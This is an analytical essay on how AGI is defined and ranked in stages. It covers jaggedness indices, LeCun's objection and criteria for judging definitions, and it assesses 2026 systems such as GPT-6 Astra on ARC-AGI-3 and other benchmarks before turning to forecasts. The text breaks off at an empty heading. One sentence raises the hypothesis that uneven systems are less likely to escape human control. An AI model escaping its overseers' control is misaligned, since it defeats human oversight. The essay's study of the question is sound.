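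Suppose a system outperforms people at 60 per cent of all paid work, measured by wages, without supervision. It does tax returns, legal research, programming and customer service, but it can't learn a card game from a friend or count the lines that meet at a point in a diagram. It would be an AGI under OpenAI's charter but not even a minimal AGI under Legg's definition, because most people can learn the game and count the lines. A labour minister would be right to care more about the charter's definition, since the system could put millions of people out of work, but a researcher who wanted to know whether machines had general intelligence would learn more from its failure at the card game.

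A minimal AGI with the abilities of an adult who never trained for a profession would outperform people at very little paid work, because employers would mostly compare it with workers who already know the job. It would also fail Ngo's test for most values of t, because the test compares it with experts.

This second machine might soon be put to work. If it can learn as people do, its owners could train one copy as a bookkeeper for two years and then duplicate it. They could do the same for every other occupation that people can learn without using their hands. Minimal AGI might then lead to economically valuable AI in roughly the time of one apprenticeship, provided that the copies keep what the original learned and running them costs less than a person's wages.

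People rarely work entirely without help. A new employee asks where the files are, and a surgeon who finds something unexpected may call a colleague into the operating theatre. If testers count every question as a loss of autonomy, a system that guesses will score higher than one that asks. Morris and colleagues avoid this by requiring a general system to know when to ask for help, and they expect even a fully autonomous agent to consult people when it should. A fairer test would let the system ask whatever a competent person in the same job would ask. It would penalize only questions that such a person wouldn't need to ask and mistakes the system made by not asking.

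## Whether systems with uneven abilities can be ranked in stages

All staged definitions of AGI face an objection that has nothing to do with where their boundaries lie:

1. The name of a stage tells people what a system can do only if its abilities rise roughly together.
2. The abilities of AI systems do not rise together.
3. The name of a stage therefore leaves out much of what people need to know about an AI system.

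School years work well as stages because a fourteen-year-old who can do algebra can almost always read a bus timetable too. AI systems are less predictable, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that leading systems match or exceed experts on standard tests in many professional and scientific subjects but still fail at some basic tasks. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) cites an experiment in which AI helped management consultants with some realistic tasks but made their work worse on others that looked similar.

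People are uneven too, but they can often make up for their weaknesses. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) gives the example of a student who puts off studying, gets a D on a midterm and then works much harder. It argues that people can recover from a run of errors because they monitor their own work, even if a machine is better at the individual steps. The objection therefore requires only that doing one thing well be better evidence of a person's other abilities than of a machine's, which seems true even though human abilities are uneven.

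### Two systems and three abilities

Suppose that testers score two invented systems out of 100 on three abilities:

| System | Programming | Memory | Dealing with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 20 | 50 |
| B | 55 | 60 | 65 |

Neither system is better at everything. If the three abilities count equally, B wins by 60 to 55. If programming counts for 60 per cent and the others for 20 per cent each, A wins by 71 to 58. If memory and dealing with people have equal weights, A wins whenever programming has more than about 41 per cent of the total weight.

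The systems themselves don't determine which weights are right. A software company and a care home would choose different weights, and both choices could be sensible. Some rankings don't depend on the weights, though. A system that scored 97, 65 and 70 would beat both A and B under any weighting.

Testers can also avoid weights by setting a pass mark for each ability. With a pass mark of 50 for every ability, B qualifies and A fails because of its memory. But pass marks of 80 for programming, 20 for memory and 50 for dealing with people would reverse the result, so someone still has to decide how much of each ability is enough.

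A system fails Legg's test for minimal AGI if it has even one persistent gap in what people can typically do. This largely protects his first stage from the objection, because a pass shows that the system has no such gap, though not how far it exceeds typical human ability. The objection is stronger against schemes such as Levels of AGI, in which a system needs to reach a level only on most tasks. The objection also applies to systems that fail Legg's test, because "not yet a minimal AGI" could describe both A and a pocket calculator.

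Whether a system's best or worst performance matters more depends on what people want it for. The essay *On Jaggedness* points out that one correct proof solves a mathematical problem, so a research team can tolerate many failures. A company that runs a public chatbot can't, because a single bad conversation may do terrible harm.

### An index of unevenness

Two Google DeepMind reports from 2026 cite *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* on this problem. Burnell and colleagues cite it in explaining that systems could have many kinds of cognitive profile, and Genewein and colleagues in warning that progress in AI may also be uneven. Morris, Altman and colleagues defend levels as a floor of general ability and propose a single number for how uneven a system is.

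Anyone ranking AI systems with uneven abilities first has to choose which abilities to compare, and each of three options has drawbacks. A list of mental faculties fits on one page but may be a poor guide to practical work. Practical skills mean more to users, but one European list has about 14,000 of them. Records of what people use AI for would interest policymakers, but such records show changes only after they happen.

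For each task, Morris, Altman and colleagues calculate how far the system is from the human average:

$$z'_i = \max\left(-C,\ \min\left(C,\ \frac{x_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right)\right)$$

Here $x_i$ is the system's score on task $i$, $\mu_i$ is the average human score and $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the human scores. $C$ is a limit, for example 3, that stops one enormous strength from dominating the result. The jaggedness index, $J$, is the standard deviation of these values over all $N$ tasks, where $\bar z'$ is their average:

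$$J = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(z'_i-\bar z')^2}$$

They illustrate the method with two of Google's models and two tests. The tests are AIME 2025, a mathematics competition marked out of 15, and ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. The numbers in brackets are standard deviations from the human average.

| Measure | Human average | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
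| Mathematics | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 (+1.99) | 14.25 (+2.29) |
| Visual puzzles | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% (−1.02) | 75% (+0.47) |
| Jaggedness index | | | 1.50 | 0.91 |

The newer model is better at both and also less uneven, because it improved more on the puzzles, where Gemini 2.5 Pro was weak.

Two tests are far too few for a conclusion about either model, and Morris, Altman and colleagues present the figures only as an illustration. The index also depends on the tests' maximum scores. A system with full marks on both tests would be 2.50 standard deviations above the human average in mathematics and 1.57 above it on the puzzles, so its index would be 0.47 even though it had made no mistakes. Gemini 3 Pro was already close to full marks in mathematics, so its measured lead there could hardly grow, however much it improved. Part of any future fall in the index could therefore reflect tests that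 had become too easy.

Morris, Altman and colleagues also compare the models with different groups of people, using those they treat as experts for mathematics and people more generally for the puzzles. If they had used ordinary adults for mathematics too, both models would probably have looked more uneven.

Even a perfect index couldn't replace stages. A system two standard deviations below the human average at everything would have an index of 0, as would a system two standard deviations above it. A "smooth" system in this sense has the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses as people, at whatever level. A buyer would need both the level and the index, and would still have to check the full profile to see which abilities were weak.

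Morris, Altman and colleagues suggest that the index might help to predict how AI affects jobs. A very uneven system leaves gaps for people to fill, so it may make their work more valuable. A system with even abilities might have little effect until it became cheaper than human workers, and then replace them quickly. They suggest that the index might also help to predict how safe a system is. An uneven system may depend on people to finish a complicated plan, which makes it less likely to escape their control, but it could also be very skilled in one field and lack the common sense to avoid accidents. They offer these as hypotheses for researchers to test.

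Unevenness in abilities may be temporary, because a sufficiently advanced system might teach itself whatever it was bad at. Stage names would then work well for superintelligence but remain unreliable for the earlier systems that people have to classify now.

### LeCun's objection to the word "general"

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on AI, thinks the idea of general intelligence is a mistake. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports the argument he made on a podcast. He said that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised and our sense of being general is "simply an illusion". As an example, he said people play chess badly compared with machines because they don't have enough memory to explore the possible moves.

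Hassabis replied publicly that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some extent, but argued that the human brain could in principle learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data. He was impressed that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess at all.

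LeCun and three colleagues developed his side of the argument in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They reply that what a brain could learn with unlimited time and memory is irrelevant, because people never have either. In practice, they say, people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems and don't notice the rest. Even Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards.

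This is a good reason not to call human intelligence universal, but it does little to weaken Legg's stages. Minimal AGI only has to do what people can typically do, so if that is a narrow range compared with all possible problems, the machine can be equally narrow. It would be able to hold a conversation, plan a journey and learn a card game, and no earlier machine could do everything on such a list.

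Goldfeder and colleagues say their argument is about more than a word. They think people who believe human intelligence is general will aim to imitate humans, and so neglect useful things that humans can't do. That is a reasonable warning against treating full AGI as the final stage, but Legg doesn't do so, since he includes a further stage for abilities beyond the human range.

They want researchers to aim for superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI) instead. An SAI could learn to exceed people at anything important that people do, and could also learn to do useful things that people can't. They would measure progress by how quickly a system learns new tasks. They say a useful definition must be feasible, consistent and possible to assess, and that existing definitions of AGI fail to meet these criteria. They consider *A Definition of AGI* inconsistent because it calls human abilities general,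 and the definition in OpenAI's charter impossible to assess because the list of valuable tasks keeps growing.

They consider the definition in Levels of AGI infeasible because a system with finite resources can't do well at an unlimited range of tasks. This is their weakest criticism, because the definition requires good performance on most of the cognitive tasks that people do, which is a long but finite list.

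The problem of weights also applies to SAI. Suppose system A learns a new programming language in an hour and a new board game in a month, while system B needs a week for each. To say which system adapts faster, someone has to decide how much each task matters. Someone also has to decide which tasks are "important". And because SAI is a single goal, a system could make enormous progress towards it without reaching any named stage.

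### Effects and goals

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who see AI as a "normal technology", object to treating AGI as a milestone. They argue that AI's effects depend on how people deploy it, so the day a system reaches some level of ability need not be important. Genewein and colleagues describe this possibility as one in which AGI could have profound effects, but no larger than those of the internet or smartphones, and slow enough for societies to adapt.

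Much can change as costs fall, even if a system stays at the same stage. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed piece of AI work could fall by three quarters each year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years. Almost any business could then afford the work, even if the system doing it were no more capable. Genewein and colleagues expect much larger changes than Narayanan and Kapoor do, but they too doubt that human-level AGI would arrive in a single transformative step, and think a series of changes may be more likely.

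Levels of AGI rates ability, not deployment, so Morris and colleagues can accept that it doesn't predict effects. The ratings are still useful for judging what might soon become possible. A government estimating next year's job losses also needs to know about prices, laws and how quickly firms change the way they work.

Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that researchers should not make AGI the goal of their field. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) describes a related view, that people disagree about AGI because they disagree about which abilities and futures are worth building towards. More test results couldn't settle that disagreement. For example, a care home that prefers the invented system B to A cares more about other things than programming, and hasn't overlooked any evidence about how well each system programs.

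This argument is convincing against one official ranking but less convincing against stages, because people can use a stage as a warning instead of a goal. A safety regulator might want to know when a system can plan as well as a typical adult, even if she hopes nobody ever builds one. She would also be judging what matters, but she could state that judgement openly and let others argue with it.

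### Six ways to judge a definition

Aguilera Briones doesn't offer another definition of AGI. He proposes six criteria for judging the existing ones, for cases in which people must publicly settle whether a system counts:

1. **Testability.** Independent evaluators can find out whether a system meets the definition.
2. **Generality.** A system must succeed across very different areas that nobody can change after seeing its results, or in conditions it was not prepared for.
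3. **Autonomy.** The definition states whether a system must act on its own or may simply respond to requests. Either answer is acceptable, but silence is not.
4. **Comparison.** The standard is precise, including any reference group.
5. **Stability.** Results keep their meaning when the definition changes, and changes do not apply to results that people already know.
6. **Governance.** Evaluators record who wrote the definition, who benefits from a particular verdict, who certifies it, whether anyone outside can check or appeal, and who can change the rules.

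He rates definitions as high, partial or low on the first five criteria. He gives no score for governance, because a company can write a good definition even if it would profit from the result. He does not add up the ratings, because that would bring back the problem of how to weight them.

| Type of definition | Example | Testability | Generality | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
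| Better than people at tasks | A composite of popular claims | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Economic | OpenAI's charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Staged | Levels of AGI | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Psychological tests | *A Definition of AGI* | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Efficiency of learning | François Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
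| Refusal to set a threshold | The argument from values | Low | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated |

Aguilera Briones chose and rated the definitions himself, and he acknowledges that independent evaluators have yet to try his method. Some of the ratings look generous. He gives *A Definition of AGI* a high mark for testability although it has no official exam. He also gives Levels of AGI a high mark for generality, but Morris and colleagues left the list of tasks open, and under Aguilera Briones's own rule, a list that people can adjust when they apply the definition should earn only a partial mark.

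The ratings would also depend on the definition's purpose. Aguilera Briones notes that a definition meant to trigger safety measures early should tolerate false alarms, but one used to settle a contract should not.

He applies the method to a common type of claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. The claim can succeed if doing better at a chosen set of tasks is enough. It fails under *A Definition of AGI*, which also uses a well-educated adult as its standard but requires a match across the whole range of abilities. Two people can therefore name the same reference group and mean very different things by AGI. His evidence comes from 2024 and 2025, so it doesn't settle the question for newer systems.

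Staged schemes give critics less reason to change the definition of AGI when a system meets it. A critic who doesn't want to admit that a system has reached a single threshold can demand something harder, but if there are several levels, the critic can agree that the system is Competent and still insist that it is not Expert. Aguilera Briones credits Levels of AGI for this, but gives it only a partial mark for stability because it has no established procedure for changing the levels or the tests.

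Levels of AGI comes from Google DeepMind, which has a stake in how people rate its systems, and the paper provides for no outside certification or appeal. Aguilera Briones worries particularly about countries that regulate AI using definitions written elsewhere. He thinks a country that borrows a definition should be able to examine it, challenge it and refuse later changes, though he doesn't think every country needs its own.

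A good revision procedure would not be enough to keep results comparable. The organisers of ARC-AGI publicly explained why they replaced their first set of puzzles with a harder one, numbered the new version and did not apply it to old results. Aguilera Briones approves of how they did this but gives them only a partial mark for stability, because scores on the two versions can't be compared directly. Google DeepMind could reduce this problem for Levels of AGI by testing several older systems on both the old and the new tasks whenever the list changed. Readers could then see how much of a change in level came from the system and how much from the test.

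## Where the AI systems of 2026 fall

The three big American AI laboratories introduced new flagship systems in autumn 2026. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and within about a month Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists newer models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Neon, and GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6 Astra matters most to the argument about stages, because executives at OpenAI and Nvidia have linked it to the arrival of AGI.

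These systems rank differently on different tests. Google's own figures, reported in ASCII.jp's *Gemini、ついに覚醒か グーグル「Gemini 4 Argon」AstraやOpus 5.5超えるベンチマークも*, give Argon 68.9 per cent on a test of knowledge work, against 67.0 for Opus 5.5 and 63.1 for Astra. On a test of software engineering, Astra beats Argon by 65.5 per cent to 55.0. The November systems also vary in ability from task to task. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank GPT-6.2 Astra first on a set of professional tasks but call it bad at software engineering.

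### Mathematics beyond most experts

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 97.6 per cent on the revised version, compared with 87.8 for Claude Fable 5.1. It gives no human score, so nobody can convert the result into a percentile. This doesn't matter for minimal AGI, since hardly any adult could attempt the problems. But to show that Astra was at the 99th percentile of mathematicians, testers would have to give mathematicians the same problems under similar conditions.

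OpenAI also credits Astra with new results about prime numbers. Mathematicians had known for more than a decade that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann recently lowered that number to 240, and OpenAI says Astra helped lower it to 186. Astra also improved part of a bound on unusually large gaps between primes that had not changed for more than 80 years. OpenAI published both proofs, so specialists can check them, but the word "helped" leaves it unclear how much of the first result was Astra's.

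In October 2026, OpenAI published a much larger but less certain collection of mathematics, 722 manuscripts written by a model that it had not released. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, but OpenAI said that the results without such proofs could contain errors. Even when there is a Lean proof, people still have to check that the formal statement matches the claim in the manuscript. Genewein and colleagues include the manuscripts in their examples of what AI can do today at great expense and might do for a few dollars in future. A different model wrote the manuscripts, so they are evidence of what AI can do but not of Astra's abilities.

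### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, is the test that comes closest to Legg's idea of comparing machines with ordinary people. It has turn-based games on a grid of 64 by 64 squares. *Schema* (2026) counts 25 public games, 55 for the organisers' own evaluations and 55 for a competition. Players get no instructions, so they have to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. Later levels combine the rules in harder ways.

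*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, reports that about 500 members of the public, who were not chosen for their skill at puzzles, played the games first. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ten people tried each game, and the designers kept only games that were easy for humans. The human baseline for each level is roughly the median number of actions among the people who finished it. A system that needs more actions than that loses credit quadratically, so one that takes twice as many earns only about a quarter of the credit.

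A typical person would therefore score well below 100 per cent. About half of those who finish a level need more actions than the median, and people who give up don't affect the baseline. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from game records that the average human tester scored 48 per cent. OpenAI benefits from a low human score, but the scoring rule makes such a figure plausible.

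Astra's score depends heavily on the harness, the software that shows the model each position and passes on its moves:

| Harness | What the model keeps between moves | Astra's best score | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Notes that it chooses to write | 62.7% | $26,098 |
| Provider Adapter | Its hidden reasoning, with summaries of long conversations | 99.9% | $18,817 |

The harness affected Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. TNW also warns against the popular comparison of Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, because Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra's improvement over Sol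 in that harness was still very large, from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent.

ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. The Provider Adapter seems fairer for a comparison with people, because a person remembers why she made her last move and would play worse if she forgot everything except her notes. Astra may reach the level required for minimal AGI on these games with either setup, because 62.7 per cent is also above OpenAI's estimate for the average tester, although the two figures may come from different games.

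With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once leading systems understand the rules, they generally play about as efficiently as people do. It had expected machines to need much more exploration than people, even in games they could solve. Astra cost roughly $340 for each of the 55 games in the organisers' set, compared with about $13 for a human attempt, but Legg's definition sets no limit on cost.

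By 22 November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed 100 per cent for GPT-6.2, 99.09 for Gemini 4 Carbon, 97.72 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 97.46 for Gemini 4 Argon. The table has no score for Claude Opus 5.5 and doesn't list the harness each system used.

Machines therefore no longer obviously lag behind people at working out an unfamiliar game. But the human players attempted about nine games in 90 minutes, so the test covers roughly ten minutes of learning at a time, not whether a system can get better at a job over six months. It is also a weak test of sight, because in OpenAI's own runs the model received each position as text, whereas people saw a picture. ARC Prize adds that the games have fixed rules and goals, unlike most of life.

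### Screens, pictures and memory

OpenAI's results for Astra include several tests of working with computers and images. None of the scores comes with a human one.

| Test | What the system does | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 | Carries out tasks on a computer | 65.7% | 72.6% |
| AutomationBench | Completes business processes that involve several programs | 18.1% | 41.4% |
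| ScreenSpot-Pro | Finds the right place on a picture of a screen | 76.9% | 92.7% |
| BenchCAD | Reconstructs three-dimensional objects as computer code | 83.3% | 95.9% |
| OpenScore String Quartets | Reads printed music | 0.19 out of 1 | 0.84 out of 1 |

Astra's 72.6 per cent on OSWorld includes partial credit, so it isn't the share of tasks that Astra finished. Anthropic reports 89.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, according to TecAdmin, but on a later version of the test. The best AutomationBench score that TecAdmin mentions is 53.9 per cent, for Gemini 4 Carbon.

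These numbers show progress, but not whether a system has reached a human level. Office workers who use the same programs every day might score 95 per cent on AutomationBench, while adults new to those programs might score 20 per cent. The first group would be the right comparison for Competent AGI. For minimal AGI, testers would have to decide how much training a typical person should get before taking the test.

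The image results suggest that visual reasoning has improved since December 2025, when Legg said that systems struggled to count the lines meeting at a point. Reading music requires seeing exactly which line a note sits on, and Astra reads music far better than Sol. But reading music and modelling objects in code are specialised skills, so neither score replaces a test that compares systems with a sample of ordinary adults on simple diagrams.

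For long-term memory, OpenAI describes a new feature in its coding product, Codex, that lets Astra keep notes when its context window fills up and search earlier parts of the work for details the notes left out. This would help a programmer, because the system could look up why a repair failed the day before. The notes don't change the model's weights, however, so the feature is closer to keeping records than to learning a skill. Tom's Guide reports that in April 2026 Hassabis listed memory, consistent reasoning and continuous learning as unsolved problems. Astra came out five months later and may have narrowed the first two gaps, but direct evidence on continuous learning would require following a system through weeks or months of the same work.

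Reliability is also hard to judge. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, OpenAI measured a hallucination (false statement) rate of 4.2 per cent for Astra in an internal test, down from 12.2 per cent for Sol. The independent firm Artificial Analysis also found an improvement, but its rates were 51 per cent for Astra and 92 per cent for Sol. The two sets of rates are too far apart to be measuring the same thing, and neither shows how often an ordinary user would be misled.

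Zvi Mowshowitz describes a more basic problem in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. He says that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty working out what the user wanted it to do. This is a reviewer's judgement, but if testers confirmed it, the problem would count directly against minimal AGI, because most people can understand an ordinary request.

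### Which stages the evidence supports

Nobody has shown that any AI system of 2026 is a minimal AGI, and these systems would probably fail Legg's test because they still seem to lack continual learning.

The evidence for failure could be stronger, however, since much of it comes from reviewers' impressions and from Legg and Hassabis, who work for one of OpenAI's main competitors. The evidence for a pass is even weaker, because Legg's test needs human results on perhaps thousands of tasks, and only ARC-AGI-3, of the tests described above, comes with results from ordinary people.

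**Competent AGI** is more plausible. It requires a system to match the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks, and Astra is surely far above the median at mathematics. The best systems of late 2026 may well qualify if "most" means 51 per cent, but their scores on business processes make this doubtful if it means 90 per cent. Settling this would require results from skilled adults on the same tasks, and the scores companies publish at launch mostly compare one AI with another. Without those results, the safe rating is at least Emerging.

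Almost all the evidence for **full AGI** comes from mathematics. A leading specialist would be proud to publish a lower bound on prime gaps, but that result answers a question mathematicians had already asked. Hassabis asks for a new theory of physics or a new genre of art, and none of the results here is either. Even a result of that kind would not make these systems full AGI, because they still lack some abilities that people typically have.

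These systems do not meet any definition of **artificial superintelligence**. Mowshowitz reports that the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra "surpasses top human intelligence in some domains". Even if that is true, the model would not qualify, because the definitions all require superhuman ability across a wide range of tasks.

### The claim that AGI has arrived

At the launch of Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that people might look back in a couple of years and decide that AGI was created at about this time. "I think it might be about this model," he said. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was more definite, writing "AGI has arrived" on X, according to Free Press Journal's *'AGI Has Arrived'*, and noting that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia systems. Both men have a commercial interest in the claim, which is a reason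 to ask for evidence but doesn't make them wrong.

OpenAI has no single position on whether Astra is AGI. Goldstuck notes in *AI is now superior to humans* that OpenAI never calls it AGI on the launch page. When reporters pressed Brockman, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" and said he personally thought Astra qualified. A few days earlier, Altman had called AGI at best "a very poorly defined term", according to Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release*.

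Legg disagreed within two weeks, calling it premature to say that anyone had achieved AGI, according to a CNA report that also mentions the claims from Nvidia and OpenAI. ARC Prize called Astra's results a major milestone but said "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Marcus had written in June, before Astra existed, that AGI was not close and would not arrive this decade.

Marcus and Brockman may disagree mainly about which stage counts as AGI. Marcus uses Hassabis's definition, which is close to full AGI. Brockman pointed to models that solve hundred-year-old mathematics problems and are useful at work and at home. Someone could accept everything Brockman said about Astra and still agree with Marcus that it is nothing like an Einstein or a Picasso.

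Legg's disagreement with Brockman is harder to explain in this way, because Legg thinks that even minimal AGI, a modest stage, is still to come. If Brockman accepted Legg's definition, they would disagree about a fact that testers could investigate, namely whether Astra lacks anything that people can typically do. But if AGI is a spiritual concept, it is difficult to say what result would change Brockman's mind.

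ARC Prize and OpenAI agree on the scores but disagree about what to conclude from them. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra has shown this ability in a particular kind of game. ARC-AGI-3 was not built to test whether a system that learns a game in a few minutes can also learn a profession.

The definition in OpenAI's charter raises a separate factual question: whether Astra outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Its score of 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench is evidence that it doesn't, but isn't decisive without a human score for comparison. Live Science reports that Astra also ranked below Sol on Artificial Analysis's version of a test that covers 44 occupations. The professional tasks that Kan and colleagues use can't settle the question either, because the researchers chose 11 fields in which they expect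 AI to matter most, such as chip design and finance, and deliberately left out others, such as government and real estate.

Anyone who says AGI arrived with Astra also has to explain why GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't count. On Artificial Analysis's general index, Astra scored 61.2 and Sol 60.9, while Claude Fable 5.1 had already reached 65.7. The best evidence for separating them is probably ARC-AGI-3, where Astra did far better than Sol in the same harness. This is good evidence that Astra learns unfamiliar games much better than Sol, but a system can make that advance without reaching any of Legg's stages.

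## How the choice of stage changes a forecast

Legg gives separate dates for separate stages, which few forecasters do. In the December 2025 interview for Google DeepMind, he put the chance of minimal AGI by 2028 at 50 per cent and expected full AGI "three, four, five, six years later". If minimal AGI came in 2028, full AGI would come between 2031 and 2034. He expected superintelligence to follow but gave no date for it.

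### Legg's date since 2009

Legg told Fry that his forecast was on his blog from 2009. In a post that December, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, he wrote that 2025 was the most likely year for "roughly human level AGI" and that 2028 was his expected value, the average of all the possible years weighted by how likely he thought each one was. He was 90 per cent confident that the date would fall between 2018 and 2036. He did not say in the post that the chance of AGI by 2028 was 50 per cent.

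A forecast's average date can be later than the year by which the chance reaches 50 per cent, because a small chance of a very late date raises the average. In 2011 Legg described his forecast as a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of late dates. With 2025 as the most likely year and 2028 as the average, such a distribution reaches 50 per cent in about 2027, so "50 per cent by 2028" is a fair summary of what he believed in 2009.

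It is harder to tell whether Legg was forecasting the same kind of machine, because the 2009 post doesn't define "human level". A reader at the time could have taken the term to include abilities like Einstein's, which Legg now reserves for full AGI.

One reader, Carl Shulman, asked how Legg could be so confident when others with similar knowledge disagreed. Legg replied that he knew very few people who followed neuroscience, AGI design and the growth of computing power, and those he had asked gave similar dates. He admitted that his choice of whom to ask had quite likely biased the result.

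AI Business reported that Legg repeated the 50 per cent figure in March 2024, and CNA reported that he was still "comfortable" with it in September 2026. The business magazine Inc. Russia reported that he raised it in November to 65 per cent "до 2028 года", which usually means "before 2028" but can also mean "by 2028". At the end of November 2026, the start of 2028 was 13 months away and the end was 25 months away. If the chance of AGI arriving were the same every month, 65 per cent would mean about 8 per cent a month over 13 months, or about 4 per cent a month over 25. The magazine also wrote "AGI" without "minimal", although the 50 per cent figure was for minimal AGI and the new one presumably is too.

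All these figures are estimates of when the technology will exist. In 2024, Legg thought its practical deployment was decades away. By December 2025 he expected AI to change some jobs much sooner, and suggested that in a few years 20 software engineers with advanced tools might do work that used to need 100. A company planning its hiring would learn more from that estimate than from a forecast date for minimal AGI.

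### Hassabis's changing forecast

Hassabis has brought his date forward twice in less than a year, according to Tom's Guide and Marcus.

| When he spoke | His forecast for AGI | Years this implies |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 5 to 10 years away | 2030–2035 |
| January 2026 | 5 to 10 years away | 2031–2036 |
| About the end of May 2026 | 2030, plus or minus a year | 2029–2031 |
| October 2026 | 2 to 3 years away | 2028–2029 |

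He may have changed his mind about the pace of progress, but he may also have changed what he was forecasting. His January definition included physical intelligence, and he said robots were still "way off" in that area. A month later he mentioned only cognitive abilities. In September, according to CNA, Google DeepMind defined AGI as a system with the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. Leaving out physical intelligence would make his forecast date earlier even if his expectations about progress had not changed.

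Tom's Guide quotes no definition of AGI from Hassabis's October interview, which makes his forecast hard to compare with Legg's. In January the two almost agreed, because Hassabis's AGI was close to full AGI and his dates overlapped with the 2031–2034 range that Legg's figures imply. By October, Hassabis's date for AGI was close to Legg's date for minimal AGI. Either Hassabis now expected a machine with Einstein's abilities several years sooner than Legg had, or he was using the term for something easier to build.

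Hassabis has acknowledged that he intended some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take AI more seriously. He can have that aim and still believe the forecast, but the aim is another reason to ask him for a definition along with the date.

### Two questions for the same crowd

Metaculus is a website where members of the public make forecasts. It has one question about "weakly general AI" and another about the "first general AI system". Each requires a single system to meet four conditions:

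| Condition | "Weakly general AI" | "First general AI system" |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a text-only Turing test | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and sound, in which the judges try to expose it |
| Language or knowledge | Score 90% at working out what ambiguous pronouns refer to | Average 90% on a large test of academic subjects, with at least 75% in each |
| Mathematics or programming | Reach the 75th percentile of students in SAT mathematics | Solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
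| Learning or physical skill | Explore every room of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model car from written instructions |
| Median date in July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |

The model car condition may account for much of the four-year gap. A program without a body could be a full AGI by Legg's definition and never meet it.

The easier question requires that a system saw fewer than ten SAT papers during training, which developers who train on much of the internet can hardly guarantee. The question could therefore stay open long after machines can do everything it lists, until someone builds and tests a system under its rules. The August 2028 forecast depends partly on whether forecasters expect anyone to do so.

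Wording had a much larger effect in a 2023 survey of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report, gives the survey's median dates as 2047 for high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. It explains that full automation requires economic deployment as well as ability.

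The survey told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, for both questions, so slow adoption shouldn't explain the gap. It defined full automation as the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. On a literal reading, full automation should therefore come no later than high-level machine intelligence, yet the median answer put it 69 years later. Respondents may have pictured a list of separate exercises when they read "task" and a surgeon or a head teacher when they read "occupation".

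Even when the definition stays the same, the form of the question can change the answer by 10 to 15 years. For example, a survey can ask for the year by which the chance of AGI reaches 50 per cent, or for the chance of AGI by a particular year. Forecasts also moved earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, from 2060 to 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and from 2164 to 2116 for full automation. These figures are better evidence of a change in researchers' expectations than of when either event will happen.

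### A demanding panel and an undefined prediction

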